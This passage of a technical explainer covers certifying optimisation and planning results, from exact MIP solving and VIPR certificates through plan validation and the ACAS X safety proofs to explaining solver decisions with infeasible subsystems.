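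Solvers also contain programming errors, as one would expect in software of several hundred thousand lines. *Certifying MIP-Based Presolve Reductions for 0–1 Integer Linear Programs* (Hoen, Oertel and colleagues, 2024) cites documented cases in which leading solvers wrongly reported that a problem had no answer or that they had found an optimum, or returned solutions that broke the constraints. An operator can catch a broken constraint by substituting the numbers. A false optimum is much harder to notice because the answer is usable but worse than it should be. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2017) reports that wrong answers are rare, but that most people who wanted to confirm an optimum could only run several solvers and see whether they agreed. Agreement does not rule out an error, because solvers that use the same method could make the same mistake.

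Hojny and colleagues go further, saying that floating-point solvers cannot produce independently verifiable certificates. That is true of the reports such solvers normally give, but their numbers can still be used to build a proof. For example, a solver might return a demand price of 50.0000001 for the dispatch problem, with 30 for A's capacity and zero for B's. These prices narrowly break both dual constraints. Raising each capacity price by 0.0000001 repairs them and gives an exact bound of 4,499.999995, which is slightly lower but certainly true. *Exact Optimality Certification of QPLIB 2096 through Complete Set Partitioning* (2026) takes the same approach to one benchmark problem. Its floating-point solver could suggest an answer, but acceptance depended only on exact checks of the answer's value, the price inequalities and the original coefficients.

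### Exact arithmetic and VIPR certificates

When decisions must be whole numbers, a proof has to cover every case in the search. A solver can produce such a proof if it makes no rounding errors and records its reasoning. SCIP, an open-source solver, has offered this to ordinary users since version 10, released in November 2025. In its exact mode, it reads every coefficient as a fraction and allows no tolerances.

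Calculating entirely in fractions would be very slow, so SCIP still uses floating-point numbers where it safely can. It does this by controlling the direction of rounding. When it calculates a lower bound on cost, it rounds down, so the error can only weaken the bound. SCIP calls an exact linear-programming solver when these faster methods fail, and at certain other points in the search. In *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis in a Numerically Exact MIP Solver*, Borst, Eifler and Gleixner (2024) used controlled rounding to add two standard techniques to exact SCIP, and its running time on a benchmark set fell by 23%.

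The record of the reasoning is a file in a format called VIPR, which Cheung and colleagues designed so that a short program could check it from top to bottom. The file states the problem in exact numbers, gives the solution and the bounds that the solver claims for it, and then lists derived statements, each with its reason. For the lender, let x, y and z be 1 if it approves the 6,000, 5,000 and 4,000 loans respectively. In thousands, the budget constraint is 6x + 5y + 4z ≤ 10, and the profit is 500x + 450y + 300z. The solution is x = 1, y = 0, z = 1, with a profit of 800. A certificate that nothing earns more could look like this:

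| Line | Statement | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ≤ 0 | assumption | line 1 |
| 2 | x ≥ 1 | assumption | line 2 |
| 3 | y ≤ 0 | assumption | line 3 |
| 4 | y ≥ 1 | assumption | line 4 |
| 5 | profit ≤ 750 | 500 × line 1, plus 450 × (y ≤ 1), plus 300 × (z ≤ 1) | line 1 |
| 6 | profit ≤ 800 | 500 × (x ≤ 1), plus 450 × line 3, plus 300 × (z ≤ 1) | line 3 |
| 7 | 0 ≥ 1 | 6 × line 2, plus 5 × line 4, plus 4 × (z ≥ 0), minus the budget constraint | lines 2 and 4 |
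| 8 | profit ≤ 800 | lines 6 and 7 cover both values of y | line 2 |
| 9 | profit ≤ 800 | lines 5 and 8 cover both values of x | nothing |

Lines 5 to 7 use the same kind of multiplication and addition as the dispatch proof. Lines 8 and 9 recombine the cases, which Cheung and colleagues call *unsplitting*. Line 7 is an absurdity, so no permitted selection approves both large loans, and line 8 only has to account for line 6. The last line depends on no assumption, so it holds for every selection. VIPR also has a rounding rule, which can lower a bound of 860 to 850 here because every possible profit is a multiple of 50.

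A checker only has to multiply, add, round and keep track of assumptions, so it doesn't need to implement branch and bound. But the certificate can be very large, because a hard problem may need millions of cases and nobody knows a format that is always short. Among the 39 easier problems in the 2017 tests that both versions of the solver finished, the average certificate took 77 megabytes. Checking took 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 48 seconds for solving and writing the file. Much of the content can be redundant. A tool that removes unneeded lines cut one certificate from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes, because the first bound had already proved the optimum and the rest of the search was only used to find a solution that reached it.

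A certificate can also prove the bounds on either side of a gap. Cheung and colleagues checked the bounds in files from runs that had hit a limit on time or file size. The lender could certify its unfinished run in the same way, proving that the best profit lies between 750 and 860.

### What the certificate from SCIP 10 covers

Before the search starts, a solver simplifies the problem, for example by fixing variables or deleting constraints that can't matter. Solvers often can't finish without this stage, called *presolving*. SCIP's VIPR certificate covers only the steps after it. SCIP also writes a file that lets a checker confirm that the final answer satisfies the original constraints, so the check would catch an unlawful answer caused by a faulty simplification. But if presolving had wrongly removed the best answer, the certificate would still pass, and the operator would have a valid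 schedule with a false proof that no cheaper one exists.

The obstacle is partly logical, because VIPR can only derive statements that hold for every permitted answer, whereas presolving may discard permitted answers as long as one of the best remains. Suppose two applicants ask for identical loans with identical expected profits. A presolver may add the rule "approve the second only if you approve the first". Some permitted selections break that rule, so VIPR cannot derive it from the original constraints. Hoen and colleagues handle such steps with VeriPB, a different proof format for problems in which every variable is 0 or 1. The certificate includes a substitution, which in this case swaps the two applicants. The checker confirms that the swap turns any selection that breaks the new rule into one that obeys it and is at least as good.

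SCIP 10 can certify presolving separately in this way, but only for 0–1 problems with integer data. That would include the lender's problem but not the dispatch problem, because its outputs vary continuously. An operator who wants the proof to cover everything could switch presolving off, but the solver would then take longer and might not reach an answer.

In *RPX*, Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a more recent checker that also accepts continuous variables. They built it for AI agents that rewrite optimisation problems to make them easier to solve. For every solution of either version, the certificate must show how to construct a solution of the other that is no worse. In their small example, an agent replaces two switches on consecutive links of a network, which cost 1 and 2 to open, with a single switch that costs 3. Solutions that pointlessly open only one link have no exact counterpart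 in the new version, but the best value is the same. RPX accepted a certificate for an agent's reformulation of each of 240 benchmark problems, usually in under a second, and in a separate test it rejected all 12,544 certificates known to be invalid. The timings exclude producing the certificates. The study does not report a random sample of attempts, so the 240 successes do not show how often an agent's reformulation is wrong. They do suggest that checking the final pair of problems can be quick even when nobody knows how the agent got from one to the other.

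Exact solving is still slow. Hojny and colleagues compared SCIP's exact mode with ordinary SCIP on 350 test cases that at least one of their settings could solve within two hours. Ordinary SCIP solved 342 and exact mode solved 161. Exact mode was about seven times slower on the cases that every setting solved and about eleven times slower over all 350. Much of the gap arises because exact mode lacks techniques that nobody has yet adapted to exact arithmetic. Exact mode was three to four times slower than a version of SCIP without those techniques. Writing and checking the certificate adds time, but no more than the solving took.

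### Who checks the checker

With a certificate, the user has to trust a small checker instead of a large solver, but the checker can also have faults. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023) forged certificates that viprchk, the checker released with the VIPR format, still accepted in July 2024.

One forged certificate is for the problem of maximising x₁ + x₂, where each variable is 0 or 1. The optimum is 2. The certificate gives the solution x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, which has the value 1, and then includes the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, with that solution as the justification. But a solution with the value 1 proves only that the optimum is *at least* 1. The lender would make the same mistake if it found a selection that earned 750 and concluded that no selection could earn more. The format's written specification had never set out the conditions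 for this kind of step, and viprchk accepted it.

Another forged file stated a bound for a problem that has no solutions, and supplied neither a solution nor a derivation. The checker printed that it had successfully checked a solution. In a third experiment, Wood and colleagues altered a number that sets when the checker may delete a line from memory. Every derivation was still correct, but viprchk rejected the file.

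They think an established solver is unlikely to produce files like these, and they confirmed that all 106 certificates they tested from the 2017 experiments were valid. Their repair starts by defining exactly what makes a certificate valid, ignoring the memory hints. A program translates each certificate into one long logical formula without unknowns, and a general-purpose logic solver, cvc5, checks whether it is true. Using the verification tool Why3, they proved that the formula is true exactly when the certificate is valid. The proof covers the design of the translation but not the roughly 4,500 lines of C++ that carry it out, so a user still has to trust that code and cvc5. On the easier problems, their method averaged 104 seconds even though it spread the work over many processors, while viprchk averaged 42.

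Hojny and colleagues also point to a checker with a more extensive correctness proof. Its developers verified it in HOL4, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and it is available through CakeML, a framework for verified software. Anyone whose need for a certificate justifies producing one should probably use this checker too.

Even a perfect checker only confirms the answer to the problem written in the file. In *Chvátal's Conjecture Holds for Ground Sets of Seven Elements*, Eifler, Gleixner and Pulaj (2018) used exact SCIP to prove part of a conjecture about families of sets that had been open since 1974. They wrote an integer program that would have a solution if the conjecture failed for ground sets of that size, so proving that no solution exists would prove the conjecture for those sets. But a typing error in one constraint could have made the program unsolvable even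 if the conjecture were false. They therefore used Coq, another proof-checking program, to confirm that the certificate's input data stated the problem they meant. An operator rarely has such a precise definition to check against, but can at least confirm that the costs, capacities and demand in the certificate match the records they came from.

### Accepting a gap or demanding a certificate

A gap is acceptable when it is small compared with the other uncertainties in the decision. If the operator's demand forecast could be off by 3 MW, the hour's cost could shift by 150 euros at the dual price, so spending another hour of computing to close a 45-euro gap would make little sense. It would make more sense in a kidney exchange, where the gap might be one more transplant. A gap is no use for yes-or-no claims, such as that no counterexample exists or that a circuit can never reach a forbidden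 state.

A certificate is worth producing when a false claim of optimality would do real damage and would otherwise go unnoticed. This is clearly true of mathematical proofs and circuit verification, and it might be true of a contract award in which a losing bidder disputes that the winning combination was the cheapest. Exact mode will often be too slow for a schedule that an operator recomputes every hour. Checking the constraints in exact arithmetic and repairing the dual prices takes very little time by comparison, and it gives a valid bound even when it does not prove the optimum.

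The operator can also combine the two, using a fast ordinary solver to find the schedule and the exact solver only to certify a bound. This works because a schedule's feasibility doesn't depend on which solver found it. A certified gap of 2% is stronger evidence than an unsupported claim that the gap is zero.

### Several best answers

Suppose a third plant, C, has the same capacity and cost as B. The missing 50 MW can come from B, from C or from both, and the hour costs 4,500 in every case. Prices of 50 on demand and 30 on A's capacity prove that all these schedules are optimal. If C's owner asks why B ran and C did not, the answer "because B was in the cheapest schedule" is true but does not explain the choice, since C was in a schedule that was just as cheap.

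Something outside the specification probably determined the choice. It may have been the order of the plants in the input file or the seed of a random-number generator. It may have been presolving, because some of the simplifications that Hoen and colleagues describe delete optimal answers as long as one remains. Likewise, if the presolver's rule favours the first of the two identical loan applicants, the second may miss out on a loan because of her place in a list.

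The operator can find out whether C was tied by requiring it to supply the 50 MW and solving again. If the cost is still 4,500, cost was not the reason C was left out. The same method answers many "why not?" questions. Accepting a gap makes the choice harder to explain. With a gap of 1%, a solver may return any schedule that costs up to 4,545, so it could run C in place of B even if C charged 50.90, and the only explanation would be where the search stopped.

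People who will have to defend such choices should therefore specify how to break ties before they run the solver. The operator can first find the lowest cost, then cap the cost at 4,500 and minimise something else, such as emissions. The lender could draw lots between its two identical applicants and record the draw, so that it can at least give the second applicant a true answer when she asks why the other one got the loan.

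## Checking a plan and proving a policy safe

A program checks a power schedule by substituting its numbers into the constraints. A plan needs a different check because each action changes the situation in which the next one starts.

### A delivery plan in PDDL

Most research planners read problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). As Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a PDDL problem has two parts. The domain file defines the object types, the facts that can hold about objects and the available actions. The task file lists the actual objects, the facts that hold at the start and the goal. A *state* is the set of facts true at one moment, and every fact outside the set is false.

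In PDDL, the conditions that an action needs are its preconditions, and the changes that it makes are its effects. Driving a truck could look like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

To drive from one city to another, the truck must be in the first city, and a road must lead to the second. Afterwards the truck is in the second city and no longer in the first.

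Suppose a truck and a package are in Paris, a road leads to London, and the goal is to have the package in London. A valid plan has three steps:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | Truck in Paris, package in Paris |
| 1 | Load the package in Paris | Truck in Paris, package in Paris | Truck in Paris, package in the truck |
| 2 | Drive from Paris to London | Truck in Paris, road to London | Truck in London, package in the truck |
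| 3 | Unload the package in London | Truck in London, package in the truck | Truck in London, package in London |

VAL, a widely used plan validator, carries out this procedure for any task in the parts of PDDL it supports. The work grows with the length of the plan, not the number of possible plans, so VAL can check long plans. Corrêa and colleagues used it to check plans that language models wrote, including one of 1,729 steps.

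Swapping the first two actions makes the truck leave before anyone loads the package. The drive passes, since the truck is in Paris and the road exists. Loading the package then requires the truck to be in Paris, but it is in London, so the validator rejects the plan at step 2. If the original plan instead leaves out the unloading, every action passes and the plan fails only the final check, because the package is still in the truck.

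The validator takes the action definitions as given. If the engineer had forgotten the last part of the drive action, which removes the truck from the city it leaves, the truck would be in both cities after the drive, and the swapped plan would pass. No plan validator can detect this mistake, because the plan is valid for the world the file describes.

### What search adds

To say that no plan exists, or that none is cheaper, a planner has to rule out all the plans that it didn't return.

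A task like this one has finitely many states, so a planner that explores every reachable state is complete if it has enough time and memory, which it often doesn't. With one truck, ten cities and ten packages, the truck can be in any city and each package can be in any city or in the truck, which makes 10 × 11¹⁰, or about 259 billion, states.

Planners therefore use a *heuristic*, an estimate of the time or other resources still needed to reach the goal, to decide where to search first. If the heuristic never overestimates, the A* method returns an optimal plan. Suppose the truck can reach London through Calais, with 3 hours to Calais and 4 more to London, or through Dieppe, with 2 hours to Dieppe and 7 more to London. The heuristic gives 3 hours remaining from Calais and 6 from Dieppe. A* always extends the route with the lowest sum of hours spent and estimated hours remaining. That sum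 is 6 for Calais and 8 for Dieppe, so A* extends the Calais route and reaches London in 7 hours. Any route through Dieppe takes at least 8 hours, so the planner can stop.

If the heuristic had estimated 7 remaining hours from Calais, the sum there would have been 10. A* would have gone through Dieppe, reached London in 9 hours and stopped, wrongly treating 9 as the optimum. A heuristic that never overestimates gives a limit that no real answer can beat, as the relaxation does in branch and bound.

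When a planner reports that no plan exists, it can support the claim with an *unsolvability certificate*. If the original task had no road, for example, the certificate could describe the set of states in which the truck is in Paris and the package is either in Paris or in the truck. A checker confirms that the starting state belongs to this set, that no state in it satisfies the goal, and that no action leads out of it. Loading and unloading in Paris stay within the set, and driving is impossible without a road, so no sequence of actions delivers the package. The checker doesn't have to repeat the search, and a short description can sometimes cover billions of states.

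Such a certificate can also prove that a plan is optimal. All times in the route problem are whole hours, so if we add a limit of 6 hours, a proof that no plan meets it shows that the 7-hour route is the fastest.

Few planners offer all of this. Fast Downward, an open-source planning system, can run A* with heuristics that never overestimate, and some research versions of it can write unsolvability certificates. Many fast planners are *satisficing*, meaning they look for any valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues compared three of these, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won the agile and satisficing tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition. A user can validate the plans these planners produce but can't conclude that a plan is optimal.

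A failed search does not show that a task is impossible. With 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task, the planner LAMA solved 15 of the 45 tasks in the Spanner domain. Language models found plans for all 45, which the plan validator VAL confirmed, so the 30 tasks LAMA failed to solve did have solutions.

### Choosing actions when outcomes are uncertain

A planner needs a policy rather than a fixed plan if a pilot may respond late or another aircraft may turn. The usual environment model for computing a policy is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It lists the states, the actions available in each, the cost of each step, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

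In a toy collision-avoidance problem, two aircraft are on a collision course with two time steps left. At each step the system can stay silent, in which case they remain on a collision course with probability 0.3, or alert the pilot, which reduces the probability to 0.01. Once they leave the collision course, they do not return to it. Each alert carries a penalty of 10, because pilots dislike interruptions, and a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000.

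*Dynamic programming* solves the problem backwards from the end. If V(k) is the lowest expected cost with k steps left and the aircraft still on course, then V(0) = 1,000 and

V(k) = min{0.3 × V(k−1), 10 + 0.01 × V(k−1)}

With one step left, the average penalty is 300 for silence and 10 + 10 = 20 for an alert, so the system should alert. With two steps left, the penalty is 0.3 × 20 = 6 for silence and 10 + 0.2 = 10.2 for an alert, so it should stay silent. The optimal policy is to wait and alert at the last step if the aircraft are still on course.

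The optimal policy leads to a near-collision with probability 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. Alerting at both steps would reduce that probability by a factor of thirty, to 0.0001. The policy is optimal only for the costs the designer chose. If the cost of a near-collision were set at 2,500, alerting at both steps would be optimal.

*Probabilistic model checking* programs, such as PRISM and Storm, compute such probabilities for much larger systems and compare them with a specification. Once the policy is fixed, each state has known probabilities of leading to the others, and the program solves the resulting equations for the chance of ever reaching a forbidden state. The optimal policy would violate a specification that allows a near-collision with probability at most 0.001, and the cautious policy would satisfy it. The program can also compute the highest probability of a near-collision under any policy,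 which is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 here. If pilots ignore one alert in ten, the figure of 0.01 and all the results computed from it are wrong.

### What a bound per run allows

Suppose a proof shows that a system fails with probability at most 0.001 in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs can be as high as

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So the system can meet its bound and still be more likely than not to fail at least once. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 independent runs below 1%, the bound per run has to be about one in 100,000.

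Without independence, the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere up to 100%. Suppose exactly one run in each batch of 1,000 fails, and every run is equally likely to be the one. Each run then has a failure probability of 0.001, but every batch contains a failure. At the other extreme, a batch might have a 0.1% chance of a shared fault that makes all 1,000 runs fail, and otherwise have no failures. The expected number of failures per batch is one in both cases, so an operator can't tell from the bound alone which pattern to prepare for.

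The operator also has to know what counts as a run. A probability of 0.001 per flight is very different from 0.001 per close encounter with another aircraft, which most flights never have.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed TCAS. It tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, advises the pilot to change or maintain vertical speed. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) examined a development version with sixteen advisories for encounters with one other aircraft, ranging from "do not climb at more than 2,000 feet a minute" to "climb at 2,500 feet a minute or more".

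The designers optimised the advisories as in the toy example. They described encounters as an MDP, gave near-collisions a large negative value and advisories a small negative value, and used dynamic programming to score each advisory at each point on a grid of states. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the grid points and picks the advisory with the highest score, subject to some further rules. Like the toy policy, it often starts with no advisory or a mild one and issues stronger ones only if the danger persists.

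Von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied probabilistic model checking to an MDP based on this design. Jeannin and colleagues object that such an analysis inherits the design's approximations, including its division of continuous motion into discrete steps, and needs repeating for every new version. They wanted a proof based on a separate description of how aircraft move, but the table divides the state space into more than 29 million interpolation regions, too many to verify directly.

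### Safe regions

Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out the *safe region* of each advisory without using the table. This region is a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory always prevents a near-collision, if the assumptions about the two aircraft hold.

Suppose two aircraft approach head-on in level flight at the same height, and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more, which is 25 feet a second. The proof assumes that she accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, or about 8 feet per second squared. If she responds at once:

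1. She reaches 25 feet a second after about 3.1 seconds, by which time she has climbed 39 feet.
2. From then on, her height gain after t seconds is at least 25t − 39 feet.
3. She needs to be more than 100 feet higher when the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet, so that moment must be more than about 5.6 seconds away.

At a closing speed of 800 feet a second, the other aircraft is in the safe region if it is more than about 4,900 feet away. The slowest permitted climb determines this boundary, since a pilot who climbs faster ends up higher.

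A delay in the pilot's response changes the result considerably. If the pilot stays level for five seconds before responding, she needs about 10.6 seconds. But the proof allows for the worst she could do during the delay. If that includes accelerating downwards at half the rate of gravity, she loses 200 feet and is descending at 80 feet a second when she begins to comply. She then needs about 45 seconds in total, and the boundary moves out to about 36,000 feet. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that such a pilot may be unrealistic.

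ACAS X makes discrete decisions while the aircraft move continuously, and a system that combines the two is called *hybrid*. Jeannin and colleagues modeled the motion with differential equations and wrote their proofs in KeYmaera X, a program for constructing and checking proofs about hybrid systems. They proved that no near-collision occurs if the encounter starts in the safe region of some advisory and ACAS X only issues advisories whose safe regions contain the current state. The proof resembles the unsolvability certificate because it shows that no round of advice and motion leads out of the safe states.

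The theorem that allows for delay rests on these assumptions:

- The pilot begins to comply within a set time and then accelerates at a minimum rate. ACAS X's designers assumed five seconds and a quarter of gravity for a first advisory, and three seconds and a third of gravity for a strengthened one.
- Before she complies, her vertical acceleration stays within a fixed limit.
- The horizontal velocity of one aircraft relative to the other is constant.
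- The other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed.

None of these assumptions is certain to hold in flight, so somebody would have to monitor them. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting advice. A theorem that assumes pilots comply with TCAS does not apply when a pilot follows the controller instead.

### Comparing the table with the safe regions

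Jeannin and colleagues then checked all of the roughly 648 billion states stored in the table. This took about eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition while another available advisory satisfied it.

When Jeannin and colleagues required the first advisory to be safe for ever, they found about 15 billion counterexamples under each of sixteen combinations of delay and acceleration. In another 10 to 13 billion states, no available advisory satisfied the condition. These counts are hard to turn into percentages because the total number of states is unclear. Jeannin and colleagues say that this check covered about 196 billion states, those with no earlier advisory in force, but the table dimensions they list imply about 20 billion, which is fewer than the counterexamples and unresolvable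 states combined.

Many of the counterexamples would not lead to a collision, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The designers also objected that ACAS X is designed to begin with mild advice, which it can correct later. Jeannin and colleagues responded by defining an advisory as *safeable* if it is already safe or a later advisory can still make it safe. With this condition, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

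A lower count of safeable counterexamples doesn't always mean less danger, because a state counts only if it has a safeable alternative advisory. With almost no free acceleration, the count fell from 266 million when the pilot responded at once to 32 million when she took five seconds. Over the same range, the number of states with no provably safeable advisory rose from 11.0 to 11.6 billion, because slower responses removed the alternatives.

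In one counterexample to the stricter condition, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet a minute towards another that is 4,000 feet away, 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet a minute. They would be closest horizontally after 20 seconds. If the first pilot kept climbing, her aircraft would by then be about 560 feet above the other. But the table's advice is "do not climb", and if she responds by levelling off with a vertical acceleration of a quarter of gravity and gets no further advice, the two aircraft pass about 30 feet apart vertically. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour independently through simulation and was addressing it in a later version.

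A later correction cannot always help. In another case, two descending aircraft are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically. The lower one receives the table's advisory to maintain its descent of 2,000 feet a minute. By the time its pilot can respond to a second advisory, seven seconds later, even the strongest descent, 2,500 feet a minute, is too slow, and it is too late to climb. If the first advisory had been "do not descend", later advice could have prevented the near-collision.

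The proof established a condition that the ACAS X table sometimes failed to meet, so it did not establish that ACAS X is safe. Jeannin and colleagues describe their comparison as a test rather than a verification, because it covered only the stored states. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between those states and estimates positions from imperfect sensors. The designers received the counterexamples as difficult encounters to use in testing the full system.

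### Letting the other aircraft manoeuvre

Assuming that an intruder keeps a constant vertical speed makes a proof easier, but a real pilot who sees another aircraft coming may well climb or descend. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer treated the encounter as a game between two players who choose their accelerations independently in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). They proved that the pilot with ACAS X has a *winning strategy*, a way of choosing her acceleration that prevents a near-collision whatever the intruder does within its limits.

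In the version with vertical manoeuvres, the intruder can accelerate up or down at any rate up to c, and can change its acceleration at any time. The pilot cannot react to each change, because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. She therefore accelerates at the normal minimum rate plus c. Even if the intruder accelerates at c in the same direction, her acceleration relative to it is still the normal minimum rate, so the earlier safe region remains valid for the relative motion. Once she is moving away from it vertically at the target speed, she keeps accelerating at c to offset any acceleration by the intruder.

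Her aircraft must therefore be more manoeuvrable than the intruder. If both the normal minimum and c are a quarter of gravity, she must be able to accelerate at half of gravity. The next part of the strategy may also require a faster climb than an airliner can manage, because ten seconds of acceleration at a quarter of gravity adds about 4,800 feet a minute to the climb rate. The model can't rule this out because it includes only the relative vertical speed of the two aircraft.

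The game theorem also gives a weaker guarantee about the pilot. Jeannin and colleagues proved that every permitted way of following a safe advisory avoids a near-collision, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues proved only that at least one way does. A pilot who accelerates at the usual minimum complies with the advisory but may not be following a strategy that avoids a near-collision.

In another version, the intruder can change its horizontal speed or direction within limits, but the advisory must be safe without later corrections. Cleaveland and colleagues also proved a theorem for safeable advisories when the intruder manoeuvres vertically. They left the combination of horizontal manoeuvres and later corrections for future work.

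### The human effort

*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin, 2022) estimates that the earlier ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work. Much of that time went into arithmetic. A region is naturally defined as safe if the aircraft stay apart at every future time t, but checking billions of states required an equivalent formula without "every t". A general algorithm can remove such phrases in principle, but its running time grows extremely fast with the number of variables, and the proofs had up to 18. People therefore had to derive the formula by hand and split the proof into manageable pieces.

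The game proofs needed even more guidance. For the simplest game, Cleaveland and colleagues wrote 163 proof instructions, which KeYmaera X checked in 18 seconds. Their longest proof, for safeable advisories, had 3,402 instructions and took half an hour to check.

Verification can take a long time even when arithmetic isn't the main difficulty. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (Brat, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which four verification experts, a software engineer and an aerospace engineer spent several person-months on the control system of a simulated airliner. Much of that time went into making the requirements precise. The team started with 88 requirements and derived 20 properties to check, but three of those properties concerned parts that the simulation did not contain. Most of the properties also depended on assumptions about the aircraft's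 physics, which experts confirmed but nobody proved.

Kheterpal and colleagues automated the step from "every t" to a formula that a program can evaluate directly. Their method uses the fact that as a rectangle moves along a path, its corners trace most of the boundary of the area it sweeps. The rest comes from the rectangle's outline at the points on the path where different corners start tracing the boundary. For one ACAS X manoeuvre, with all quantities left as symbols, their program found the formula in 0.57 seconds. The general algorithm took 1.1 seconds on the same case, starting from equations that no longer contained time. For a drone's turn, the new method took 45 seconds, while the general algorithm had no answer after eight hours. Their program doesn't yet produce a proof that KeYmaera X or another proof checker could verify, so a user has to trust both the published argument and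 the code.

More recent work tries to reuse proofs after a design changes. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) revisits the first ACAS X theorem, which Jeannin and colleagues had proved with the "every t" definition and then transferred to the directly computable formula. The two definitions agree only under certain conditions, such as that some constants are not negative, so one could not simply replace the other. The original transfer took more than 200 proof instructions. Prebet and Platzer added a method that finds what has to be true at the point of the change and requires a proof of only that, which reduced the transfer to 16 instructions. The saving applies only to the transfer, not to the hundreds of hours spent on the whole proof.

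Prebet and Platzer used the same approach to replace a controller that senses continuously with one that checks at intervals, as real software does. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at 2. With continuous sensing, it can wait until it is 40 metres from an obstacle before braking. If it checks only every half second, it could accelerate until the next check, so it has to brake if it is within 54.35 metres at a check. They carried the safety proof over from the continuous controller to the interval-based one in four changes, each needing about ten manual steps or fewer.

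## Explaining an optimiser's or planner's decision to the person affected

Suppose somebody who lives beside plant A, the cheaper plant in the dispatch problem, asks why it runs at its full 100 MW. On a real grid, the operator could send her thousands of constraints and the log of the solver's search. These records would be faithful, since they contain everything that determined the schedule, but she would probably never find her answer in them. She wants to know why the operator doesn't take only 80 MW from A. A solver can help answer that question by searching for a schedule with A at 80 MW.

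### Turning "why not?" into a conflict

The method has three steps:

1. Write the suggestion as a constraint: a ≤ 80.
2. Add a constraint that the result must be no worse than the present schedule: 20a + 50b ≤ 4,500.
3. Combine both with the original constraints, and have the solver look for a small set of constraints that cannot all hold together.

The set should be an *irreducible infeasible subsystem* (IIS), meaning that its members can't all be satisfied together, but removing any one makes the rest satisfiable. Here the IIS consists of the suggestion, the cost ceiling and the demand constraint, a + b ≥ 150. If A supplies at most 80 MW, B has to supply at least 70, and the hour costs at least 80 × 20 + 70 × 50 = 5,100 euros. Without the suggestion, the operator could keep the present schedule. Without the demand constraint, it could switch both plants off, and without the ceiling, it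 could run them at 80 and 70 MW. The answer needn't mention the capacity limits, because they play no part in the conflict. In a problem with thousands of constraints, the answer might leave out nearly all of them.

The operator can now tell the resident that B would have to make up the missing 20 MW at 50 euros instead of 20, which would add 600 euros to the hour's cost. The IIS shows only that her suggestion can't be carried out for 4,500 euros. To get the 600-euro figure, the operator has to drop the ceiling and solve again. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, use the same three steps but leave out such figures because they consider numerical comparisons undesirable in explanations. That seems wrong for the resident, who needs the number to judge whether cleaner air is worth the extra cost.

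Sometimes the solver finds no conflict, as with plant C, which costs the same as B. A truthful answer to C's owner is then that C would have been just as good a choice.

### More than one conflict

Suppose the resident asks for at most 40 MW from A. B would then have to supply 110 MW, which exceeds its capacity of 100 MW, so her suggestion is impossible at any price. The problem now has two IISs. Both contain her suggestion and the demand constraint, but one also contains B's capacity limit and the other the cost ceiling. If the operator shows her only the conflict with the ceiling, she will conclude that her idea is too expensive and might start raising money for an impossible plan.

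A common way to find an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS) is to remove the constraints one at a time and check whether the rest still conflict. If they do, the program leaves that constraint out for good. Otherwise, it puts the constraint back. The constraints that remain at the end form an IIS, but which one depends on the order of the tests. If the program tests B's capacity limit first, the other constraints still conflict because of the cost ceiling, so the capacity limit is left out of the explanation.

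Lera-Leri and colleagues treat an IIS that contains the ceiling as a sign that the request is compatible with the rules and merely gives a worse result. The 40 MW example shows that such a request can still be incompatible with the rules. A simple remedy is to remove the ceiling first and check whether the conflict remains. If it does, the request is impossible. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) makes the same distinction for satellites that photograph the Earth. Its program first checks whether any schedule could include a rejected order. If one could, it then works out which other orders the schedule would lose and how much value.

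Khan, who works for Serana AI, tested this on one constructed case with three satellites and ten orders, seven of them impossible to schedule. He compared the conflicts with explanations from a program that only inspected the finished schedule. For two of the seven orders, that program listed both a missing ground-station contact and a lack of storage, although the lack of storage alone made the order impossible. An operator who relied on that explanation might pay for another contact and still be unable to schedule the order.

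For three other orders, two of the satellites had no ground contact, and the third had only 1.6 gigabytes of free storage for an image that needed 1.8. The comparison program listed only the lack of contact. Khan considers such omissions the more serious failure. But he reports that removing either obstacle would have been enough, so an operator who acted on the incomplete answer would still have obtained the image, missing only the option of freeing storage, which might have been easier.

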